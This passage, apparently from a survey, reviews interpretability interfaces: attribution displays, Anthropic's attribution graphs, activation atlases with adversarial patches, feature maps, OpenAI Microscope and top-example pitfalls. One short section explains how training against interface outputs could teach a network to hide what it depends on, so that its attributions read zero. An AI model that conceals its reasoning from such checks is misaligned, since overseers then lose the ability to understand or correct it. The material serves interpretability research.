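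### A scheme for describing any interface

The article offers a general scheme for designing and comparing such displays. An interface consists of elements, and each element presents some content, such as activations or attributions, in some style. The content belongs to particular layers, which the designer has divided into units, and operations such as filtering may transform it. The scheme describes an ordinary saliency map and three of the article's own displays as follows:

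| Display | Layer | Units | Content | Presentation | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency map | Input | Pixels | Attribution to one class | Heatmap | None |
| Semantic dictionary | One hidden layer | Neurons | Activations | Generated images | Sort by activation |
| Comparison of two classes | mixed4d | Channels | Attributions and activations | Generated images, with a heatmap on hover | Filter by attribution |
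| Group view | One or more hidden layers | NMF groups | Activations | Generated images and maps | Factorize |

The scheme also includes combinations that nobody had built. One proposal adds training examples as another kind of unit, based on Koh and Liang's 2017 method for estimating how much each example influenced a prediction. A user could then ask which training photographs had most caused the floppy-ear detectors to support "labrador retriever". The scheme does not help a designer predict which combination people will understand, and the article reports no user tests of its interfaces.

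### Doubts about attribution and about training

By 2018, other researchers had shown that many attribution methods were unreliable. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" considers whether path-dependence undermines the whole idea of attribution. It argues that attribution between adjacent layers is well founded because the step from one to the next is essentially linear. For layers further apart, it reports that attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution to the pixels, and concludes that path-dependence is not the main problem. It also suggests that an interface could display how path-dependent each score is. The argument about adjacent layers is sound except for the cut-off at zero, which caused the failure with the two ears. The argument about distant layers rests on the authors' experience, and the article gives no measurements.

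People can already train a model by rating its answers. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" suggests that interfaces could also let them rate its reasons, for instance when a model discriminates in ways that its answers rarely reveal. Nearly all the methods in the article are differentiable, so a developer could train directly on what the interface shows, but the article warns that this could lead to "the model fooling us".

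The example with the ears shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer penalizes attribution to grass because a dog classifier should not depend on the background. Training could make the network ignore grass, but it could also make the network use two grass detectors in the saturated way described above, so that each has an attribution of 0 although the answer still depends on them. In response, the article mostly calls for care and more research, and it states the principle that an interface should not lead users to false conclusions about the model, but it offers no test that would detect such a network.

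### Attribution graphs for language models

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied layer-to-layer attribution to language models at the AI company Anthropic. Their attribution graphs show the steps between a prompt and the model's next token as nodes connected by arrows. Chris Olah and Shan Carter worked on both this project and the 2018 article. However, Ameisen and colleagues credit the core of their method to a 2024 paper by Dunefsky and colleagues, and the broader idea of circuits to Olah's work on vision models. Their graphs are therefore best described as similar to the Building Blocks interfaces rather than derived from them.

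Because many neurons in language models are polysemantic, the team first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's MLP layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any token. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

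For a given prompt, the method freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the model's normalization steps. It also adds correction terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The input to each feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The weight of the edge from node s to node t is:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here w(s→t) is the rate at which t's input changes with s's activation. The attribution is again activation times gradient, but it is exact for the direct connection between the two nodes because everything between them is frozen. However, it describes a substitute model, and the original model may compute the same answer in another way.

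The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the correction terms (called error nodes) and the likeliest next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the software takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. Suppose that feature F supplies three quarters of the input to a next token's logit, and feature E supplies half the input to F. E's influence through F is then 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is:

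B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The software ranks the nodes by their total influence on the most likely next tokens and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of that influence. It then prunes the edges in a similar way, keeping those that account for about 98% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt about an acronym, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, while keeping 80% left 55.

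The researchers then group nodes by hand into supernodes. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" with different capitalization and in different contexts, but only the initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers merge them. Like an NMF group, the supernode is valid for only one input, but a person decides which similarity matters. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. They describe manual grouping as subjective and laborious, and say it probably loses information.

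To check a graph, the researchers change the activations of some features in the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as predicted. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were much less accurate many layers downstream. Without the correction terms, their best transcoder for a small 18-layer model matched the original model's next token on only half of the test prompts.

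The graphs also leave out part of the explanation. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the prompt but does not show why the model attended to that option, because the attention patterns are frozen. Inactive features are missing too. In the dog example, a graph of active units would omit neuron h, which matters because the ears have switched it off. Ameisen and colleagues found a real case in features for "can't answer", which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing what kept those features off, and the researchers had to find the inactive features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

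### circuit-tracer and its Neuronpedia page

Participants in Anthropic's fellowship program worked with Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing neurons and features, to turn the method into a free software library. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release on May 29, 2025. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface with four panes. The first shows the whole graph, and when the user clicks a node, the second lists its strongest inputs and outputs. The third shows texts that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The fourth holds nodes the user has pinned, which the user can label and combine into supernodes. Users group nodes by holding G while clicking them, according to the *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI.

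Clicking through layers is similar to using the 2018 channel view, but users see dataset examples instead of generated images. The URL stores the user's pinned nodes and groups, much as the LSTMVis URL stored a view in 2016.

Hanna and colleagues demonstrated the tool on Google's Gemma-2 2B, with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a group of Texas features between Dallas and the answer, Austin. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original values. The most likely next token changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. This shows that the features can control which state the model uses. Such large changes are weaker evidence of how much the features matter at their normal strength. Ameisen and colleagues also found that they often had to overcompensate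 to change an output.

On Neuronpedia, anyone can make a graph for Gemma-2 2B or the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 without writing code. In a review of circuit tracing by researchers from five organizations, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen report that users had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site. They compare a graph to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. For some prompts, error nodes take up so much of the graph that users cannot follow the important steps.

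### Neurons or learned features

Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, and it is only worthwhile if their features make better graph nodes than the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two after setting all neurons below a chosen activation to zero, and the features did much better. They accepted, though, that graphs of raw neurons could still be useful.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that such comparisons had underrated neurons. They point out that Ameisen and colleagues did not report the simplest test, which would keep the tracing method the same and replace only the features with neurons. Other studies had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as their baseline, but these, like the coordinates of the residual stream, have no special status. Circuits built from the hidden units inside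 the layer instead were about 100 times smaller.

The attribution method also changed from integrated gradients to RelP, which multiplies each activation by a modified gradient. RelP freezes the model's nonlinear steps and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two numbers. If a gated neuron computes 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each factor by its unmodified gradient assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient assigns 3 to each, so the total matches the neuron's output of 6. RelP needed one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients it replaced used ten.

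The main test gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, sentence openings such as "The parents", after which it should prefer "are" to "is". If a circuit is good, this preference remains when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to average values, and disappears when they set the circuit itself to average values. About 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures, matching sparse autoencoder features.

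The team repeated the Dallas example with neurons in the chat version of the model. Tracing found 257 neurons, and the team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic's researchers had found with features in another model, and changing any group except "state" altered the model's top prediction. For most of 50 questions about capitals, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

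This is good evidence that neurons can form small circuits that control a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that people can understand those circuits. The grammar test compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with cross-layer transcoders, and it measured the size and effect of a circuit rather than the clarity of its parts. Even among the 23 chosen neurons, one in the "say Austin" group had a description about words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responded mainly to Houston. Neurons have the advantage of needing no extra training and leaving no error nodes. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

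### Automating the groups

The same team, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), tried to replace manual grouping with *ADAG*, which records which input tokens each neuron's activation depends on and which output logits it affects. Two neurons count as similar only if both records match, so neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions are treated as different. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering algorithm. This method is close to the 2018 suggestion of grouping neurons by their attributions, but ADAG uses many prompts at once, so its groups can describe a task instead of a single input. Users still have to choose the number of groups.

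Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. The language model GPT-5 mini describes each feature from example texts, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph. For full annotation by hand, they cite one to two hours of a researcher's time. The method found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas.

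They also compared the automatic supernodes with those people had made for 15 graphs. Another model judged them by reading a description of a supernode and picking the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time for the human-made supernodes and 81% for automatic ones made from the 50 most influential features. This test may favour the automatic method, which sorted features by the same kind of description that the judging model saw. When that model had to recognize texts that activate the features instead, both kinds of supernode scored 82%.

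The method ignores a feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections to other features. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known steps of the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues had made a similar mistake when labeling a feature by hand. Using only example texts, they concluded that it represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They discovered the mistake only after plotting the feature's activation over all pairs of two-digit numbers.

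## Activation atlases: a map of a whole layer

An activation atlas is a map of what a layer commonly represents, drawn from a million photographs. The Building Blocks interfaces and Anthropic's attribution graphs instead explain a network's response to one input at a time. Shan Carter and four colleagues at Google and OpenAI introduced activation atlases in March 2019 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, again using the image classifier InceptionV1.

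Carter and colleagues mapped common combinations of channels instead of generating one image for each channel in the layer, because channels rarely act alone. They compare individual channels to the 26 letters of the alphabet, which teach a reader less about English than its words do. Their layout drew on Andrej Karpathy's 2014 map, which used t-SNE to place photographs with similar activations side by side. Viewers of Karpathy's map had to guess what similarities the network had detected in the photographs, so the atlas displays generated images instead.

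### From a million photographs to a grid of icons

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run one million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network.
2. From each photograph, take the activations at one random position in the chosen layer, avoiding the edges. This gives a million vectors, each with one number per channel, often around 500 numbers.
3. Reduce each vector to two coordinates with UMAP, an algorithm that links every vector to its nearest neighbours and then looks for a flat layout in which the same vectors are still neighbours.
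4. Draw a grid over the layout and average the original vectors that fall within each cell.
5. Generate an image for each average. The icon can be larger where a cell holds more vectors.

The last step uses feature visualization with one change. The usual way to visualize a direction v is to maximize the dot product h · v, where h is the vector of activations that the generated image produces at some position. Carter and colleagues multiplied this by a power of the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

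(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ = (h · v) · cos(h, v)ⁿ

Suppose a layer has only two channels and a cell's average is v = (1, 0). One candidate image produces activations of (10, 10) and another produces (8, 1). The plain dot product ranks the first higher, 10 to 8, although half of its activity is in the second channel, where the average is zero. With n = 1, the scores are 7.1 and 7.9, so the second image ranks higher. The team also found that rescaling the activation space to undo its stretching in some directions could improve the pictures, but did not fully understand why.

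Each cell also has a class label. The software estimates how much each vector contributes to each class, as in the Building Blocks interfaces, then averages these estimates over the cell and displays the class with the highest average. The label is therefore a class that the cell tends to support, which may not be what the icon shows. In the middle layer mixed4c, for example, icons of open water have labels such as "starfish" and "sea lion" although they show no animals. In early layers, the contributions are so small that the top class is fairly arbitrary.

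### What changes from layer to layer

The map of mixed4c has recognizable regions. Animal heads are at the top left, with fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground below them. The ground gives way to beaches and water. On the other side are text and people. ImageNet has very few classes for people, and the cells that show them support classes for things people wear or use, such as "bow tie" and "flute". The skin colour in these icons is uniform, and the team suspected that the training photographs were the cause.

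Users can also follow paths across the map. A single person becomes a crowd along one path, and plants become blurrier along another. Carter and colleagues warn that they drew these paths on the flat map afterwards and do not know what route the paths take through the original space.

Comparing layers shows how concepts separate and combine. Two layers before mixed4c, the atlas has a vague mammal-like area, and in the next layer animals and people are separate. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, the last layer before the logits, they appear together in a single icon.

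To study one class, the user can fade icons according to how little they contribute to it. For "fireboat" in the layer mixed4d, the icons that remain visible show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, but the network can tell the two classes apart by their surroundings, since fireboats appear on water and streetcars near buildings. This is a plausible account of how the network builds a class from parts it also uses elsewhere, but Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked the examples for brevity, and the contributions in mixed4d only linearly approximate what the later layers do.

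### Class atlases and the baseball patch

A class atlas leaves out the vectors that matter little for a chosen class and lays out the rest again. For these layouts, the team generally got better results from t-SNE than from UMAP. They selected vectors in two ways. The first keeps only vectors that support the chosen class more than any other class. This gives a clean picture but can drop relevant context. Fish often appear with snorkellers, but a vector for fish may support a fish class more than it supports "snorkel", in which case this method drops it. The second keeps any vector that contributes enough to the chosen class, even if it supports another class more.

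In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the Google research blog post that announced the method, Carter describes the atlas for "great white shark". It contains water and triangular fins, as one would expect, and also something like a baseball. To compare two classes directly, the team plotted each vector horizontally by the difference between its contributions to the two, and used t-SNE to keep similar vectors together vertically. Three such comparisons suggested ways to fool the network by pasting a small picture into a photograph:

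| Photograph | Pasted picture | Intended wrong label | Suspected reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snorkel | Round, shiny metal, as on a steam locomotive | Scuba diver | Locomotive detectors also respond to air tanks |
| Grey whale | Baseball | Great white shark | One detector responds to both red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth |
| Frying pan | Noodles | Wok | Noodles probably appear more often with woks in the training photographs |

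Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the model's label to "great white shark". When the team enlarged the baseball, the label became "baseball".

They tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about 2 of 5 photographs. When they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size, the success rate rose to about 1 in 2. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that the patch did more than cover evidence for the right answer. In its announcement, OpenAI reports a success rate of 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for other patches that people designed.

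The experiment is good evidence that people can use an atlas to form a correct prediction about a network, because the team did not know to look for these patches before they saw the maps. The experiment is weaker evidence for the reasons in the table. A noise patch controls for covering the whale, but not for adding an arbitrary object. Grey whales and great white sharks are both large grey animals in water, so "great white shark" may already have been a close second in many photographs, and almost any added object might have changed the label. Pasting in objects chosen at random would have tested this. The figure of 1 in 2 also includes every photograph where at least one of several attempts worked, so some increase was to be expected.

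Carter and colleagues made modest claims for the patches. Many comparisons between classes yield no patches, many icons have no effect when pasted into an image, and the team tried only one network. Adversarial patches, which a program optimizes to fool a classifier, work far more reliably, and the team thought another approach would probably be better for finding weaknesses systematically. They were interested in their own patches because people had designed them from an understanding of the model.

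### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas shows only the activations in its sample. If the sample comes from ImageNet photographs, for example, the atlas doesn't show how the network would respond to X-rays. Sample size matters less, and 100,000 activation vectors were often enough.

The map also depends on whether it is made with UMAP or t-SNE, and on that method's parameters. If the grid is too coarse, averaging can hide an important feature. A cell may also contain vectors that are far apart in the original space, and its icon then shows a combination that the network never produces. Clustering algorithms such as k-means guarantee that each average lies close to real activations. The team tried three of them but judged the pictures worse and less interpretable. A grid also made it easier to zoom in while keeping everything in place.

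Flattening the layer also hides how its activations combine. Each activation vector combines several hundred channels, but the atlas shows only combinations from the sample. It doesn't help a user imagine new ones, and it can show few of the connections between distant regions. Carter and colleagues vaguely suspected that matrix factorization might help but did not know how.

Each atlas took between a few minutes and a few hours to compute, but this was a smaller problem than the lack of alignment between atlases. UMAP arranges each layer independently, so similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of two layers. Atlases of two slightly different models are also unaligned, so a user learns little from comparing them side by side. Partly for this reason, Carter and colleagues called atlases "inadequate to really help researchers iterate on models".

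### UMAP Tour and the alignment problem

Two years later, Li and Scheidegger (2021) described a tool that can align any two layers, even from different networks, in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*. They mention activation atlases only in a list of earlier visualizations, so although the tool looks like a fix for the atlas, it was not derived from it. Each point in UMAP Tour represents a whole photograph, much as each point in the embedding projector of Google's Language Interpretability Tool represents a test example. The same photographs appear in every map, so the software can match them across maps.

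UMAP Tour first reduces each layer to 15 dimensions instead of two. UMAP measures how badly a layout preserves neighbours with a cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ [p_ij log q_ij + (1 − p_ij) log(1 − q_ij)]

Here p_ij is the strength of the link between points i and j in the original space, and q_ij is its strength in the layout. For one GoogLeNet layer, the loss fell sharply as the layout went from two to four dimensions and levelled off at about eight. A two-dimensional map of that layer therefore loses neighbours that a layout with a few more dimensions would keep. To display 15 dimensions, the tool uses the Grand Tour, a method from 1985 that slowly rotates the points and projects them onto the screen as they move.

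To align two layers, the software looks for the rotation Q that brings one layout X as close as possible to the other, Y:

minimize ‖XQ − Y‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

The condition allows rotation and reflection but no stretching. If one layer places dogs at (1, 0) and cars at (0, 1), while another places dogs at (0, 1) and cars at (−1, 0), a quarter turn makes the two maps identical. The best Q comes from a standard matrix decomposition of XᵀY, which is quick to compute because each layout has only 15 columns.

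With the layers aligned, a user can watch photographs move as the network processes them. Li and Scheidegger saw that in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, photographs of dogs with people were near photographs of people. A few layers later, they had moved towards photographs of dogs. Photographs of people holding fish stayed apart from other photographs of fish until almost the end of the network. Li and Scheidegger also used the tool to compare a layer of GoogLeNet with one of ResNet-50. The layers had a similarity of 0.81, where 1 would mean that rotating and rescaling one could make it identical to the other. Dogs, food and vehicles were in matching places, but electronics, buildings and clothing formed a cluster only in GoogLeNet.

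How much that cluster means depends on whether UMAP preserves the large-scale arrangement of the data. Li and Scheidegger say it does so reliably, but *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which also relies on UMAP, lists failure to preserve global structure among the method's common faults. On four small networks, similarity scores from the 15-dimensional layouts correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with an established measure that uses the full activations. This supports the overall scores but can't confirm that any particular cluster is real. UMAP Tour also omits the generated icons, so viewers must guess what neighbouring photographs have in common, as they did with Karpathy's map.

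### From activations to learned features

For language models, Anthropic's researchers mapped sparse autoencoder features instead of activations. Features that point in similar directions in activation space appear close together on the map. Each point is a single feature with its own example texts, so the map needs no grid or averages. Carter and Chris Olah worked on both kinds of map. As with attribution graphs, this alone does not show that the later kind derives from the earlier one.

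The first map came in October 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders of different sizes on a one-layer language model and published an interactive UMAP of 4,608 features. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while one with 4,096 features had three. They call this feature splitting. In a second UMAP, which combined the features from three autoencoders, the base64 features formed a cluster, as did those for Arabic script. From this map, they concluded that features with related meanings point in similar directions.

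The best-known maps are of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio were close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries were further still. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder split into eleven narrower ones in the largest. Features for diseases, immune responses and vaccines formed separate areas around an immunology feature, and features for legal and social immunity formed a distant cluster.

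Anthropic publicly described the features as a "rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states. The researchers measured closeness by cosine similarity in the full space, so the evidence that related features are close together does not depend on UMAP. But the map can show only what the autoencoder has learned, much as an activation atlas can show only the activations sampled for it. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They also state in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had not solved the problem of exploring features at this scale.

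In December 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, with an interactive UMAP where developers could look for features to steer through its API. Many features for formatting tokens and repeated phrases, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, appeared in small clusters far from the rest. Goodfire suggested unusually large activations and memorization as explanations but tested neither. It has since retired the API, according to a February 2026 notice.

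Goodfire also made the later work that most resembles an atlas, *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025), which maps 10,240 features of an image generator. Each feature's icon is an image the generator produces when steered towards that feature with no text prompt. Clicking on some of the highlighted features opens a canvas where the user can paint with them. Carter and colleagues had imagined this in 2019, when they suggested using an atlas as a palette and dipping a brush into a "tree" activation. The Goodfire team credits the Building Blocks article for its method of grouping features, non-negative matrix factorization, but doesn't credit the atlas work for the palette idea. The team also warns that icons and labels are often misleading for features that represent a position, such as the corners of the image.

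*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues at Google, 2025) presents a map for a general audience of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of autoencoders for its Gemma models. A language model named the clusters, and users can search the map or hover over a point to read its label. Many features concern programming, which the team says probably reflects the training data.

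### Whether researchers rely on the maps

Most of these maps are for browsing. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) says that researchers who study autoencoder features mainly read the texts that activate a feature most, browse features one at a time, or search for a concept they already have in mind. It also says that single-level maps, including the one on Neuronpedia, are too cluttered to make discovery easy.

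A map can also mislead. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, found that UMAP had separated two features for music albums that were each other's nearest neighbours in the full space. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, UMAP showed two large clusters where another method, ball mapper, showed many small ones. Ball mapper covers the features with overlapping balls in the full space, draws one node for each ball, and connects two nodes if their balls share a feature. One node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, linking food to animals.

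Yan and colleagues use the ball mapper graph alongside UMAP, and only for features that match a list of concepts the user supplies. This makes the display readable, but users are much less likely to discover something they didn't think to list. The matching also relies on automated descriptions of the features, which may be wrong.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler keep all the features but arrange them in levels. Their tool, Concept Explorer, first shows a selection of representative features, and the user can open the region around any of them to see more. They tried it on 36,864 features from a small language model and found, for example, a rare feature for dashes and list markers inside a cluster about punctuation. However, the tool positions features by the similarity of their written descriptions, so neighbours on the map may have quite different directions in the model.

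When researchers use UMAP in an argument, they tend to limit the claims they base on it. *Embryology of a Language Model* maps tokens in context according to how parts of the model respond to them, and restricts its analysis to large-scale patterns that also hold in the original space. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, compares maps of features across models trained on different data, but gives UMAP a "primarily exploratory and qualitative role". Maps thus have some use in research, mostly for suggesting what to examine next, but there is little evidence that they do this better than a search box. Yan and colleagues and Marcílio-Jr and Eler support their designs with examples they found themselves, and neither team measured whether other people find more with a map than without one.

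## A permanent web page for every neuron: OpenAI Microscope and its successors

An activation atlas helps people find something worth examining in a layer. To discuss one neuron with colleagues, they also need a way to point to it, so everyone looks at the same evidence. OpenAI Microscope, released in April 2020, gave every neuron in a set of image classifiers its own page and link. Later sites did the same for language models, mostly with example texts instead of pictures.

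### What Microscope stored

OpenAI chose networks that interpretability researchers already studied often and compared them to the few "model organisms" on which biologists concentrate. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* (2020) reported that the eight or nine networks included AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the later ResNet v2, and that the whole collection contained millions of images.

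Microscope displayed each network as a diagram of connected layers, with hundreds of units in each layer. A unit here is a channel, although OpenAI calls it a neuron. InfoQ (2020) reported that the site could show, for each unit, images generated to excite it, dataset images that made it fire strongly, and plots of its response to families of synthetic images. The images in a family differ in only one or two ways, such as the angle of a curve.

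Little of this was new. The Deep Visualization Toolbox had shown generated images next to top photographs in 2015, and anyone could make the generated images with lucid, a free software library that OpenAI helped maintain, but doing so was tedious. OpenAI computed everything in advance, which cut the time needed to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds and spared other researchers the hundreds of hours of graphics-processor time that a systematic set of images can take.

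OpenAI's researchers say this speed helped them discover unexpected features, such as the high-low frequency detectors described in *Zoom In*. *Zoom In* came out a month before Microscope, so the team had evidently been using the tool, or an early version of it, before its public release.

### Checking a claim about a car detector

The announcement gives the example of a researcher who might claim that neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 is a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). In each label, the layer comes before the colon and the channel number after it.

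With links, a reader can open all three pages in under a minute. If the images for 4c:447 show cars, that part of the claim looks right. If the photographs for 4b:373 included plates and clock faces as well as wheels, "round things" would be a better name than "wheel detector", and the reader could reply with the same link. The link also shows which network the claim is about, which matters because at least five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation, and channel 447 in one has no particular relation to channel 447 in another.

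Microscope's pictures let readers quickly check that one channel responds to wheels and another to cars. To check that the second is "built from" the first, readers also needed the weights, which show whether the first feeds the second. *Zoom In* therefore linked 4c:447 and 4b:237 to separate pages that displayed each neuron's weights.

*Zoom In* opened a series of Distill articles called Circuits, which OpenAI hoped Microscope would support. For another article in the series, the researchers sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families, such as curve detectors and small-circle detectors. They based the families on generated images, dataset examples and the connections to neighbouring layers. Their diagrams used generated images to identify neurons. Like variable names in a program, these images were easier to remember than arbitrary numbers, but were not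 meant to capture everything the neurons did. The researchers studied some neurons for months and others for only a few minutes.

In 2021, OpenAI added every neuron in one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to Microscope. Its researchers found that most of these neurons were easy to interpret from generated images and dataset examples, although their meanings were often abstract. One neuron responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Neuron 1330 responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire. They also found disturbing associations, including one between a "Middle East" neuron, number 1895, and terrorism. Outsiders could look up these neurons online by number and judge the researchers' interpretations.

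The same work showed that a site with one page per neuron can have no page for a concept the model has learned. CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the model stored this knowledge as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complex form.

### Neuroscope and coloured text

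Neel Nanda's Neuroscope (2022) resembles Microscope in name and design, but its pages describe MLP neurons in language models. Neuroscope shows only dataset examples because generating an input for a chosen neuron works poorly with text. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) counts 25 models on the site, including four versions of GPT-2 and three Pythia models. The rest are small.

Nanda found the examples by running each model on the kind of text it had been trained on. He used 9 billion tokens for models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 2 billion for those trained on the Pile, a more varied collection. For each neuron, the site keeps the 20 texts that produced the highest activations. Garde and colleagues say these texts are 1,024 tokens long, while Gerstner and Schütze say 2,048.

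At either length, a reader would struggle to guess what activated the neuron, so the page colours each token by the neuron's activation on it. The colours can reveal very narrow patterns. For example, one neuron in a one-layer model fires on "the" after "love" in what look like comments on craft blogs.

The colours show where a neuron fired but not why. The cause may be a word many tokens earlier, if attention heads have carried information from it forward. When "the" lights up twenty times, a reader has to compare the surrounding texts to notice that "love" always comes before it.

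### How top examples mislead

Researchers already had a warning about this kind of evidence. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, Google's fill-in-the-blank language model. For a number of neurons, they looked at the ten sentences from each source that produced the highest activations. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning until they changed the source:

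| Source | What the top sentences had in common |
| --- | --- |
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked what a song meant |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They reported events and began with a date |
| Novels | A character took an object out of a pocket or bag |

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, so the high rate for neurons is not reassuring. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

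These "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not hidden units of an MLP block. Such coordinates have little special status, so their behaving like random directions is not very surprising. The figures therefore don't show how often the MLP neurons on Neuroscope would mislead in the same way. However, the causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose could affect any list of texts ranked by activation.

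One cause is that each source covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could use BERT's vectors to identify which of the four sources a sentence came from. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences at one extreme of any direction are often close neighbours and share a topic. Some annotators also see patterns more readily than others; one recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

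Suppose, as a simplified example, that a neuron's activation is 5 on questions about songs, 4 on dated events and 3 on people emptying their pockets. Separate lists from Quora, Wikipedia and novels would each show a different one of these patterns, but a single ranking across all three sources would show only the questions about songs.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, and the example suggests that researchers should keep the list from each dataset separate. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) instead relies on the variety of text in the Pile. It reports that each set of top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, and argues that neurons promoting a specific next token are less prone to the problem. This offers some protection, but the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its maximum in only one kind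 of text. It leaves weaker activations to future work.

Another remedy is to include those weaker activations. In the example, a page that also showed texts with activations near 4 and 3 would reveal the dates and the pockets. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a similar principle in one of their measurements, though they did not propose choosing examples this way. They divided the sentences from each source into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. If a direction encodes a concept along its whole length, tokens related to that concept should become steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next.

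Within a single source, between 23% and 30% of the pairs of neurons and tokens followed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four sources, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some directions in BERT seem to keep their meaning across different kinds of text. Looking at the whole range can distinguish these directions from the illusions, while looking only at the top ten sentences cannot.

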